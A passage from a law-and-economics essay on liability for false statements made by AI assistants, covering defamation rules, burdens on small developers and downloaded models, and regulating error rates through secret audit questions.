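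Liability might even help developers that tell the truth. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, describe a "warming effect" in which people have more reason to believe a speaker who would have to pay for lying. A developer with good source checks might welcome a rule that made its answers more credible than a careless competitor's.

In laboratory experiments reported in *The Credibility Effect*, Arbel (2023) found that defamation law made people trust media reports more and made them more suspicious of innocent people who did not sue. The extra trust applies to false statements as well. The suspicion would be particularly unfair with assistants, because many victims never learn what an answer said about them. Arbel's experiments concerned conventional media, so the effect may be weaker for assistants, whose users might not think about libel law.

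In the model in *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences*, moderate rules are often best, because lax rules do not deter false accusations and strict ones also deter true criticism. The result depends on how well courts can tell good claims from bad ones, so evidence that is easy to check is important. For example, a judge can quickly see that a cited page never mentions the Munich publishers, and a developer that fears liability only for errors of that kind has little reason to suppress a well-sourced report about a minister.

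The chilling effect also depends on whether the assistant has a reasonable alternative to refusing. A developer has one if it can verify a claim, attribute it to a named newspaper and link to the article. But under the Munich court's broad approach to paraphrase, even a faithful summary might create liability, which would make refusing more attractive.

### Small developers and downloaded models

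The same precautions can be much less worthwhile for a small developer. In the invented example, a start-up with 1% of the large assistant's traffic would produce ten harmful falsehoods a year. If the name and date check still cost $1 million to build, it would prevent four of them and save at most $80,000. Even under full strict liability, the start-up would not build the check, though it might buy a shared checking service. A rule that required every developer to build its own system would mainly protect large companies from competition.

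A small company may also have too little money to be deterred. If it has $500,000 and its assistant destroys a $5 million business, it can lose only the $500,000. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". One response is joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) supports this for harm from generative AI, while accepting that it may slow innovation by small developers. Its experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault by an innocent company just so the victim got paid.

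Downloaded models make it harder to decide who should pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites economic research finding that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. That is plausible for ChatGPT but less so for a downloaded model such as Gemma, because the company running it decides whether it searches the web before answering. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot by arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

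If Google were strictly liable for every copy of Gemma, its cheapest response would be to stop releasing such models, even to people who use them only for translation or coding. If only the companies running the copies were liable, Google would have a reason to reduce false accusations as long as those companies chose the more accurate models. Published error rates would help them choose, but wouldn't help with copies that individuals run at home, where there may be nobody worth suing.

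### When nobody can sue

For errors like Grok's false ballot deadlines, *q* is close to zero, so raising the damages achieves nothing. Shavell describes a similar failure for small losses. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, nobody sues, and the company has no reason to take even a precaution that costs one hundredth of the harm it would prevent.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether it is likely to escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. A lawsuit works for Wolf River because it knew which customers had cancelled and could sue a company able to pay. Voters who read a false deadline may never connect it with a ballot they did not cast, so the company is almost certain to escape a lawsuit, which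 is a strong argument for regulation in such cases.

A regulator could penalize errors without finding those voters. If it asked an assistant 1,000 election questions and found 50 wrong answers, it could estimate the error rate for similar questions at roughly 4% to 6%. Tying a penalty to that rate would give the developer a reason to prevent errors that no one had complained about. The questions would have to be new and secret each time, or the developer could correct only those 1,000 answers.
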